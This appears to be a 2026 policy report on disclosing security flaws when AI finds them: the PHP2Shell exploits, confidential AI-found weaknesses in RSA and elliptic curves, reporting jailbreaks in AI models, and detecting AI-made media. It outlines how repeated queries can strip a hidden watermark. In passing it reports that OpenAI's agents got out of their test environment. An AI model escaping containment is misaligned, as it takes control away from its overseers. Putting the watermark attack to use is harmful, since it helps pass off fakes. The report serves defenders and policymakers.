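| By 26 October | An attack succeeds against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy |

For part of that time, attackers knew more than most defenders. People running websites had heard that PHP had a serious flaw, but not which part of it was affected. Some shared their own precautions, such as blocking file uploads or turning off the feature that tracks upload progress. When someone asked whether turning off progress tracking would be enough, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard, who said "I sadly know too much," answered that only upgrading would help.

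There was no official way to protect a running site, so some owners temporarily limited access to theirs. They included the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). This precaution was disruptive but effective, and owners could take it without technical details. They needed only a credible warning that an attack was possible and a time when the fix would arrive.

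Attempts multiplied after the fixes came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), but they rarely worked. *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described the attackers' success as limited, and SC Media UK's headline on 26 October was *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

Decoys are good for detecting attempted attacks, but less useful for measuring how many real servers are compromised. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) records attempts from nine source addresses in the first 48 hours, but its decoys were too simple for any attack to succeed. Amazon wasn't sure whether the early attempts it saw would have worked on a real server.

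On 25 October, the security company Dream found traces of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken over 25 servers, some of them in a network linked to the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counted 24 compromised firewalls across four countries. The attackers had combined the PHP flaws with another one to gain full control. The breaches were serious for the organisations affected, but very few in number for software that runs most of the web.

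Irei asks whether the industry overreacted. One explanation for the low number of victims is that the attack was unreliable. In a video summarised on Tsai's page, the computer scientist Steve Bagley says an attacker has to hit the same "slot" on a server repeatedly. This works on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. The security company Wiz found no working public exploit, although partners had privately shown it some that worked against several kinds of target. Hosting companies also patched quickly. DreamHost, for example, updated its whole network by the next day.

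Nobody outside the small group handling the flaws could have known on 20 October that the attack would be so unreliable. Taking a site offline for a few hours was sensible given what people knew. The low number of victims is weak evidence that the secrecy worked, since the secret had leaked and the attack was hard to carry out anyway.

The PHP team released fixed versions of its four newest series, and source-code fixes existed for three older ones, but versions 5.4 to 7.3 had neither. Arghire reported that many servers run outdated versions. The end of secrecy on 21 October put the owners of these older sites at risk without a ready fix.

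### Whether short secrecy still works

Amazon couldn't tell how the 17 October attacker knew about the flaws. Someone in the small group that knew might have leaked them, or the attacker might have found them independently, perhaps with a model like those the researchers had used. The case therefore doesn't prove that AI rediscovered the flaws.

AI makes a small leak more dangerous. A rumour about which feature is faulty narrows the search from a whole program to a few files. In Fort's tests, cheap models recognised a FreeBSD flaw once he showed them the right function. Their false alarms would be less of a problem for an attacker than for a maintainer, because an attacker can try a bad idea on a test server with almost no effort.

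A patch reveals much more about a flaw than a rumour does. Anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what changed, though this used to take skilled people days or weeks. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears. Project Zero therefore dropped the extra 30 days for installation, which in its view created "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* likewise tells security teams to close the gap between a patch's release and its installation, because models are very good at recognising flaws that already have patches.

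Aspen Digital cites a tracker, the Zero Day Clock, that puts the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack at less than a day. The median time organisations take to fully fix flaws on the US government's list of exploited flaws has risen from 32 days to 43. The tracker's average can include only flaws that attackers used, and most flaws are never used, so the comparison is less alarming than it looks. Glasswing members disclosed far more flaws after April without a visible rise in the number exploited.

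A simple calculation shows what shorter deadlines can and can't do. Suppose an attacker has a fixed chance p of independently finding a secret flaw in any given week. The flaw then stays secret for n weeks with probability (1 − p)^n. The values of p below are invented.

| Weekly chance of rediscovery | Secret survives 30 days | Secret survives 60 days | Secret survives 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
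| 2% | 92% | 84% | 77% |
| 10% | 64% | 41% | 26% |

A 90-day deadline is tolerable if an attacker has a 2% chance of finding the flaw each week. If the chance is 10%, an attacker will probably find it well before the deadline, and a maker that takes the full 90 days when it could have fixed the flaw in 30 exposes users needlessly. Anthropic and Project Zero believe conditions have moved from roughly those in the top row towards those in the bottom row.

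But a shorter deadline helps only if it makes the software maker faster. Suppose a maker cannot fix a flaw in less than 60 days. Under the old deadline, even if there is a 10% chance each week that an attacker finds the flaw, users have a 41% chance of getting the fix first. If the finder publishes at 30 days, users have no chance, because every attacker can read about the flaw for 30 days before the fix arrives. Software makers raised this problem with Project Zero and warned that some of them might stop trying to meet a deadline they could not keep. Silvanovich accepted that an immediate change could harm users, so Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages over more than a year.

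It is therefore still worth keeping a flaw secret briefly, until a fix exists. After that, secrecy does little to stop a capable attacker, and the hospital or ministry that has to install the fix gains more than it loses from a plain account of the danger. Such organizations could also prepare for emergencies, for instance by deciding who may take a website offline at night. Silvanovich urges software makers to plan temporary protections, such as a way to disable the faulty part, since nobody can guarantee that a defender will find the next flaw first.

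### Flaws in AI models themselves

People outside the developers also find flaws in AI models, such as a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to commit a crime. Coordinated disclosure suits these flaws less well. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change its filters for every user at once, without waiting for them to install an update. But training a model to refuse one wording of a request rarely guarantees that it will refuse another, and nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so telling only one developer can leave the others exposed.

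*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI models. Testers would use a standard form to tell the developer which model the flaw affects and how to reproduce it. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against testers who follow agreed rules (a "safe harbour"). A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might concern.

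Testers need the promise of a safe harbour because their work can look like an attack. Testing a safeguard means trying to defeat it, which a developer's terms of use may forbid. A tester who risks a lawsuit or a closed account may keep quiet about a flaw, or may post it anonymously, in which case the developer learns of it when everyone else does. The main objection is that criminals could claim to be testing. A safe harbour can address this by covering only people who report promptly, avoid other users' data and stop once they have shown that the flaw exists.

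Developers have adopted the idea only in part. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Its terms support researchers' right to publish, but also ask them not to tell anyone else that a flaw exists until Anthropic gives written permission. The clause sets no deadline for that permission, although it refers researchers to the general guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the bounty. Anthropic gives other software makers 30 days. If a jailbreak also worked on a rival's model, the clause would stop the finder from warning the rival.

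Anthropic argued in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers need a way to tell each other about significant risks and remedies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum do some of this by exchanging jailbreaks, but independent testers can't use that exchange to reach every developer at once, as they could have through the centre that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

Events in June gave developers a reason to be wary of such reports. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after concerns about a reported jailbreak, according to Aspen Digital. After the order ended, Anthropic published tests of the same jailbreak on other companies' less capable models, implying that the danger wasn't unique to its own. A coordination centre could have run those tests when the report first came in, giving officials the comparison before they decided whether to act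 against one company.

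## Cryptographic weaknesses kept confidential

Coordinated disclosure works when somebody can write a fix within weeks or months and users can install it. Neither condition holds when the flaw is in an encryption method itself. Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. Most secure connections on the web depend on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two methods that each rely on a mathematical problem that should take impossibly long to solve. If someone finds a shortcut, every product that uses the method becomes weaker, even if its code has no mistakes.

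Fully fixing the weakness means replacing the method, which can take years. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method, so a bank can't switch off the old one until its cash machines, its suppliers and its customers' phones are ready. Some devices have the method fixed in their chips. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects America's classified systems, has warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026).

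Post-quantum cryptography can replace RSA and elliptic curves. Mathematicians designed it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break both older systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets America's civilian standards, published the first post-quantum standards in 2024. But a June 2026 presidential order gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most valuable systems to the new cryptography, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Other federal deadlines run to 2035, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*.

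### Why a late start does lasting damage

A software patch protects a hospital from the day it is installed, but new encryption does not protect messages that an attacker has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can decrypt it, in an advisory quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to three numbers. Data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the old method z years from now. The last message sent under the old method must stay secret until x + y years from now, so attackers have x + y − z years in which to read data that should still be secret. If the result is zero or less, the data are safe. The figures in the table are invented.

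| Data | Must stay secret (x) | Replacement takes (y) | If attackers succeed in 7 years | If attackers succeed in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's trading plans | 1 year | 5 years | Safe | Exposed for 2 years |
| A hospital's patient records | 20 years | 5 years | Exposed for 18 years | Exposed for 21 years |

Early warning is very valuable because starting a year earlier shortens any exposure by a year. But publishing the shortcut could cut z to almost nothing for any attacker with enough computing power, while y would hardly change. Under Swire's model, this is an especially hard case of information that helps both attackers and defenders.

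### The announcements of December 2026

On 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency announced that it was reviewing claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, the commonly used version of RSA (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, eight large technology companies publicly backed a faster move to post-quantum methods (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

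In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months" (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They see no immediate threat to the public.

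The companies wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said they had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies did not name the affected methods or estimate what an attack would cost. They also did not give the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported the weaknesses. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the private talks with the government began in the summer. That would mean the public waited at least ten weeks for disclosure, although the talks may have begun before the companies found anything serious.

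Unofficial accounts go further and don't obviously agree. According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that someone had broken P-256, an elliptic curve used across much of the internet. Both accounts could be true, because cryptographers call a method broken once an attack takes less work than it should, even if the attack is not yet practical.

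### What a bank, a standards body or another government can do

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had received a briefing and that everyone should assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Nearly every organisation with a website uses at least one of these.

| Who | Can do now | Can't do without more detail |
|---|---|---|
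| A bank | List where it uses RSA and elliptic curves, start with data that must stay secret longest, and refuse new equipment that it can't upgrade | Decide which method to replace first, or judge the danger to traffic that someone has already copied |
| A standards body without a briefing | Bring forward the retirement of all the older methods | Retire only the weak one, check the finding, or test whether related methods share the weakness |
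| A non-US government without a briefing | Follow the NSA's advice and ask Washington for more | Check the advice, or find out whether American spies can already use the weakness |

In Mosca's terms, the companies and the NSA are withholding a better estimate of z, the time until current encryption can be broken. A bank can reduce y, the time it needs to replace its encryption, by spending more, but it needs some idea of z to decide how much to spend. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the matter a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. The experts Geller interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush the change without enough testing and take down important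 systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic are bringing their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, at least three years before the federal deadlines. Because they know what they found, this suggests that they take it seriously. But young software companies have few old machines to replace, so a bank that copied their date might miss it.

NIST could give more specific guidance. Its 3 December statement promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods but did not name them. Soghoian points out that NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards only in light of research that Anthropic had reported, which apparently means Anthropic's published work. NIST did not directly address the private findings.

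Some governments probably know more than others. British officials confirmed an undisclosed problem within a day of the American announcement, according to a report in The Register that Tsai quotes. German officials had been checking rumours three days earlier. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, so it may well have received a briefing that Germany did not, but no government has published a list of who was told.

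### Weaknesses that developers did name

AI developers had disclosed other cryptographic results in the preceding months. In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had made it cheaper to forge signatures and recover keys in 1024-bit RSA. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

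A hospital that learns 1024-bit keys are vulnerable to an attack can search its systems for them, replace them with longer ones and ask suppliers about any device that can't take a longer key. It doesn't need to know how the attack works to do this.

Naming the method also carried little risk, because 1024-bit RSA was already obsolete. NIST had told federal agencies to stop signing with such keys by the end of 2013, so anyone still using them had had almost 13 years' notice. OpenAI and Anthropic faced a harder decision about methods that most of the internet still uses.

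| Result | Announced in 2026 | Method named? | Danger to systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher | July | Yes | None at present |
| Google DeepMind's attacks on 1024-bit RSA | November | Yes | Limited to outdated keys |
| Anthropic's work on lattices, the mathematics behind leading post-quantum methods | November | Yes | None without quantum computers of astronomical power |
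| OpenAI's and Anthropic's confidential findings | December | No | Not immediate, but otherwise undisclosed |

### Keeping the method secret and keeping the name secret

The case for withholding the attack itself is very strong. If VandeHei is right, an attacker who had the mathematics would need only computing power, which a large state can buy. Nobody could patch the internet in response, and that state could read messages already in its archives. Most defenders would gain nothing from the details, because they have to switch to post-quantum methods either way.

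Whether to name the affected method is harder to decide. The name would show attackers where to look, as the rumours about PHP did. It would also start a rush to replace the method, perhaps with another that turns out to be weak too. Even the vague announcement caused a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

But the name of the weak method may already be public. Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that the NSA, in its guidance, told operators of classified systems to remove several methods, including some that websites widely use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the choice of methods that the secret weakness may affect 256-bit elliptic curves and may be exploitable without a quantum computer. Schneier's tip points the same way, so a foreign intelligence agency has ample reason to look there and loses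 little if the rumour is false. A bank's managers can hardly spend millions on a rumour, so official silence now probably holds back defenders more than attackers.

As a compromise, a developer could tell national cybersecurity agencies, financial regulators and standards bodies which cryptographic methods to replace first and by when, without revealing the mathematics of the attack. Too many people would know which methods were weak for that to stay secret for long, but the developer could limit knowledge of the attack itself to a much smaller group.

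### The request to stop looking

The NSA also asked the companies to stop searching for weaknesses. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused AI-powered cryptography research at its request, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied. On 5 December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned a pause. One of Reuters's sources dated Anthropic's pause to October, but Anthropic published its lattice results on 30 November. It may have finished that work before the pause.

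The NSA is reportedly also considering lasting rules that would require researchers to have US security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work once the government classified it. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

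Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts secrecy about dangerous findings but opposes slowing research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) calls responsible disclosure essential, particularly when defenders need time to prepare. But she argues that people trust today's methods because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break them, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies. Slowing honest research, she argues, would leave adversaries free to find the same weaknesses. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on which products anyone buys.

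OpenAI and Anthropic cited her argument in their joint statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded more accommodating the next day, when he said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

The best reason for a pause is to prevent discoveries that could be stolen. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work, and it is reasonable to doubt how well AI companies guard their secrets after OpenAI's own agents got out of their test environment in July. But Reuters's source cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If those estimates are right, a pause gains a few months at most, while replacing the old cryptographic methods takes years.

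Postponing the search for weaknesses in RSA does limited harm, because finding another would add little to the advice that organisations already have. Delay matters more for post-quantum methods, because the world is about to rely on them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious weakness in HAWK before any production system used it, when it was still easy to abandon. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work. A pause that also covered post-quantum methods would miss the chance to find their weaknesses before they are widely used.

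Giving the NSA a first look at cryptographic weaknesses creates a conflict of interest, because the agency also reads foreign messages and can benefit from the weaknesses it is supposed to help fix. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. But the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, which it had little reason to do if it mainly wanted to exploit the findings.

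### A secret from the 1970s

The NSA and industry have kept such a discovery confidential before. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's standard from 1977. By 1974 IBM's designers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful general technique for attacking ciphers, which the NSA apparently already knew. The designers strengthened DES against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the technique and their reasons for the design choices secret.

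The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis and published it in 1990. DES resisted the technique surprisingly well. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of DES's designers at IBM, explained that the team had known about the technique and designed DES to resist it. He wrote that publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed the technique and weakened the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

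Secrecy protected DES users, including banks around the world, without their having to know about the danger, but it didn't help people who chose ciphers whose designers were unaware of differential cryptanalysis. The Japanese company NTT published one such cipher, FEAL, in 1987, and differential cryptanalysis broke it easily. Until the technique became public, anyone who relied on FEAL was using a cipher that the NSA probably knew how to attack.

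The silence also damaged trust, because critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the parts of DES that IBM had in fact strengthened. Their objection to the short key, which the agency had supported, was better founded. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days by trying possible keys.

IBM could build its defence into DES before anyone used it. In 2026 the weak methods are already widely used, so secrecy protects people only while they replace those methods. The secrecy is also unlikely to last 16 years, as it did with DES, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones.

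Users of other countries' standards could again be the last to know. Germany's electronic identity cards, for example, use elliptic curves from a German-led group instead of P-256. If the weakness affects only P-256, Germany can deal with its cards later, but if it extends to other curves of the same size, the cards may need replacing early. German officials may have been told privately which is the case, but nobody has told the companies that accept the cards.

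## Content moderation without access to the generator

Nobody can replace people's habit of believing what they see and hear the way an organisation can eventually replace weak encryption, so social networks try to recognise AI-made images, audio and video and label or remove them. How well their moderators can do this depends partly on the company that developed the generator, the model that made the file.

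### Three ways to recognise AI-made content

A signed origin record is a note inside a file about how the file was made. The main standard is Content Credentials, from a coalition called C2PA whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. The generator's developer writes the record and signs it cryptographically, so a reader can tell whether anyone has altered it. But the signature doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole record, and many programs delete it by accident.

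A hidden watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, which works on an image after a model has made it. An encoder changes the image in a way people can't see, and a matching decoder can find the pattern later, even if somebody has compressed the image. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

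A classifier doesn't need a mark because it learns the statistical differences between real and AI-made files, such as odd textures or colours, from examples of both. This makes it the main option when somebody has used an open-weight generator and switched off the marking.

| Method | What the moderator needs from the developer | If the developer withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed origin record | A record in every file, and the public key that checks the signature | The file arrives with no reliable statement of its origin |
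| Hidden watermark | The detector, or a service that runs it | The mark is there, but the moderator can't find it |
| Classifier | Sample files, ideally before release | The platform has to make its own samples after the launch and then retrain |

A moderator can't easily work around a missing watermark detector, because a watermarked image looks like any other. Missing samples are a smaller problem, since a platform can make its own on the day a generator opens to the public, so getting samples and notice before release gives it a head start of days or weeks. That could matter a lot if the launch falls just before an election.

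### How classifiers do on unfamiliar generators

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on files that people had come across. The researchers gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social networks and a free checking service had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. The files came from 88 websites and included 52 languages.

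The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real file. Guessing gives 50%. Nine open-source detectors had scored between 87% and 100% on the older academic collections that the detectors' makers had used, but they scored between 43% and 63% on the new files.

Chandra and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. They also tested commercial products.

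| Medium | Best retrained open-source detector | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 75% correct | 78% correct |
| Audio | 86% correct | 89% correct |
| Images | 69% correct | 82% correct |

None of these reached the 90% that Chandra and colleagues took as a lower bound for trained human analysts. The audio results are probably too favourable, because the labelling team used commercial audio detectors to help settle doubtful clips. The retrained audio detectors also did much worse on clips with background music, which forgers can easily add.

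Some of the gap in images was due to poor tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reached 81% by adjusting the settings of one of the same open-source methods.

Image generators have improved a great deal since 2024. In November 2026, Ding, Wang and colleagues published *AIGI-26*, a test with 126,600 images made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026 and an equal number of real photographs of similar subjects. They saved every image in the same format and removed its metadata, so that detectors couldn't use either to spot fakes. Most of the 15 detectors they tested in their published form did little better than guessing, and three caught at most 0.2% of the fakes.

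Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on a small part of the collection, about 240 images from each generator. The table shows four of the results.

| Detector | Year | Accuracy as published | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNND | 2020 | 52.8% | 84.8% |
| AIDE | 2025 | 49.7% | 87.1% |
| SAFE | 2025 | 50.0% | 57.9% |
| LTD | 2026 | 50.0% | 87.1% |

A six-year-old detector given samples from the generator beat every newer detector that had none. A developer could produce 240 images in an afternoon, so giving platforms samples before a launch would take almost no effort. SAFE's result shows that some detector designs perform poorly even with samples.

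The detector that Ding and colleagues built was the most accurate, at 88.5%, on test images from the same 26 generators as the training images. Its accuracy fell to 69.8% and 68.3% on two other collections with a different mix of generators. Platforms would therefore need fresh samples whenever an important generator came out.

Some recent work is more encouraging. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports an average AUC of 93.4% on 14 generators released after the collection used to choose the detector's final version. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) reports 90.4% accuracy across six collections. It also found that detectors such as SAFE exceeded 95% on three of those collections but scored only about 50% on the other three. A platform can't tell from a detector's published score how well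 it will work on future generators.

Even a detector that scores well can raise many false alarms. Ding and colleagues' detector caught 87.3% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the real photographs. If people uploaded a million images and 5% were AI-made, it would catch 43,650 of the 50,000 fakes but also flag 97,850 real photographs, so about 69% of the flagged images would be genuine. No platform could remove images on that evidence alone. Gowal and colleagues set the watermark detectors in their comparison to wrongly flag one unmarked image in a thousand. At that rate, a detector would flag only about 950 of the real photographs in this example. This gives moderators a strong reason to want a watermark detector, although it can recognise only images that carry its mark.

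Video is harder to moderate. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) uses 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. Nine video generators were given the first frame of each clip and a written description, and they produced 16,056 fake continuations. A propagandist could do the same with a real news photograph.

Seven conventional detectors had average AUCs between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator. If a platform tolerated false alarms on 5% of real videos, these detectors would catch between 3% and 7.5% of the fakes on average. Flagging 5% of all videos at random would catch 5% of the fakes. The best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right about 63% of the time when asked for a simple verdict.

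Models trained to detect fake videos recognised 46.0% of them, but only 1.4% after Liang and colleagues simulated the videos' passage through social media. Human reviewers could not make up for this. They recognised 52.9% of the fakes from closed generators, and only 40.7% of those from one such generator, Seedance 2.0.

*Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) also found that two standard video classifiers did little better than chance on closed generators, with AUCs of 52% and 56%. By contrast, *EA-Swin* (2026) reports that its detector was 97.4% accurate on video generators it had not trained on. Liang and colleagues didn't test that detector, and their fakes may be unusually hard to detect because each begins with a real image. Some detectors may therefore work on new video generators, but a platform using the ones Liang and colleagues tested would miss most of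 the fakes.

### Sora's first weeks

Around the start of October 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short realistic videos, along with a new app. Users could put a real person's likeness into almost any scene if that person had agreed to share it. OpenAI marked the videos in several ways, but little of this marking reached moderators.

| Mark | What OpenAI did | What a moderator could use |
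|---|---|---|
| Visible logo | Added it to clips from the app, with exceptions for some paying users | The logo, unless the uploader had removed it with one of the services that soon appeared |
| Signed origin record | Promised it on all videos, but left it out of the version for software developers | The record, if the platform read it on upload |
| Hidden watermark | Embedded it and built a detector that it called highly accurate | Nothing, because OpenAI kept the detector for internal use |

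If OpenAI also gave platforms sample videos before the launch, neither side seems to have announced it.

Within weeks, The Washington Post tested what platforms did with the origin record. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), its reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried the record and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the record, so viewers could no longer inspect it. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", and only in a description that viewers had to click to open.

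The platforms can't blame OpenAI for this, because the file carried a record of its origin when it arrived. Several of the companies that ignored the record had helped run the coalition behind the standard. OpenAI was responsible for a different problem. Once the record and the logo were gone, the only remaining mark was a hidden watermark that only OpenAI could read. In the two months after the launch, deceptive videos surged on TikTok, X, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram.

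The record could also disappear before anyone uploaded the video. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that videos saved with Sora's download button kept the record, but those saved by right-clicking lost it. In *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a user who ran a similar test found the record only in downloads without the visible logo. The two tests may have used different versions or types of account.

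A chatbot could not replace a detector. In a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of Sora videos, The Decoder reported. OpenAI doesn't claim that ChatGPT can recognise them, but NewsGuard found that its answers rarely disclosed this limitation to users.

Platforms have improved only slightly since then. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, describes a test in which a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts.

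Some of these failures come from poor coordination rather than secrecy. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own generator, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't because they weren't reading the field that Meta used. Pinterest read OpenAI's origin records but missed Google's, although both followed the same standard. A shared set of test files would probably have exposed these faults before the public did.

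### The case for restricting watermark detectors

OpenAI and Google had a serious reason to keep their detectors private in 2025. Someone who can query a detector freely can use it to work out how to defeat it. The attacker makes a small change to a marked image, runs the detector on it, keeps the change if the confidence score falls, and repeats this until the detector no longer flags the image. Swire's reasoning about attackers who can try repeatedly applies almost exactly.

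Limiting how often each user can run checks slows the attack. Gowal and colleagues list a cap on queries per second among their defences. For illustration, suppose an attacker needs 10,000 checks to clean one image. At 100 checks a second this takes less than two minutes, but at 100 checks a day it takes 100 days. An attacker with 100 accounts could still finish in a day, so the limit works only if the developer can tell who its users are. A developer can also return a plain yes or no, which gives the attacker less information than a precise score.

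With free access, an attacker who collects enough of the detector's answers may also be able to train a copy of it and practise on the copy without limit. Free access also lets an attacker try to forge watermarks on genuine material. A government could mark a real photograph of a massacre and dismiss it as AI-made, which might do more harm than failing to detect a fake.

Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks require substantial resources. In October 2025 Google offered its detector only to trusted testers. Chandra and colleagues similarly restrict access to their collection of fakes to people who can show that they work on detection or at a research institution, because a forger could use the collection to practise.

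These arguments are much weaker against giving a detector to large platforms, which are few, easy for a developer to identify, and have their own reasons to keep attackers out. Platforms also need to check huge numbers of uploads automatically, which a public web page is unlikely to allow. An attacker can still test the detector indirectly by uploading an image and watching for a label, but a platform can delay its labels or suspend an account that keeps posting slightly different copies.

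Journalists and fact-checkers are harder to serve because there are thousands of them and many work alone. A public tool with usage limits is more practical for them than vetting.

Some developers now offer a way to check whether an image came from their own generator. Google promotes Gemini's ability to recognise images from its generator, Nano Banana Pro, and NewsGuard found that it recognised all five test images even with the visible marks removed. The test was tiny, but it shows that Google no longer reserves every check for selected testers. Amazon also offers a way to check images for its hidden watermark.

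### Public detectors by law

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, seven months later than lawmakers first planned, requires some AI providers to help the public identify AI-made media. It applies to generators that the public in California can use and that have more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and run a free public detection tool. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* requires the tool to let anyone assess whether the provider's own system made or altered a file, and to show any origin data it finds.

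The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-made content so that others can detect it. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?* (2026). Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that providers don't have to mark content that was already circulating before August.

In June, the EU published a voluntary code that contains the details of detection (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that sign it promise to give detection tools to users, researchers and others with a relevant interest, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*.

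| | Google's service in October 2025 | California's AI Transparency Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the detector | Trusted testers | Anyone | Users, researchers and other relevant groups, if the provider signs the code |
| Cost to the user | Not published | Free | Usually free, though small providers may charge |
| In force | Voluntary | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
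| Files without a mark | Not covered | No general duty to recognise them | Optional, because the code considers the methods immature |

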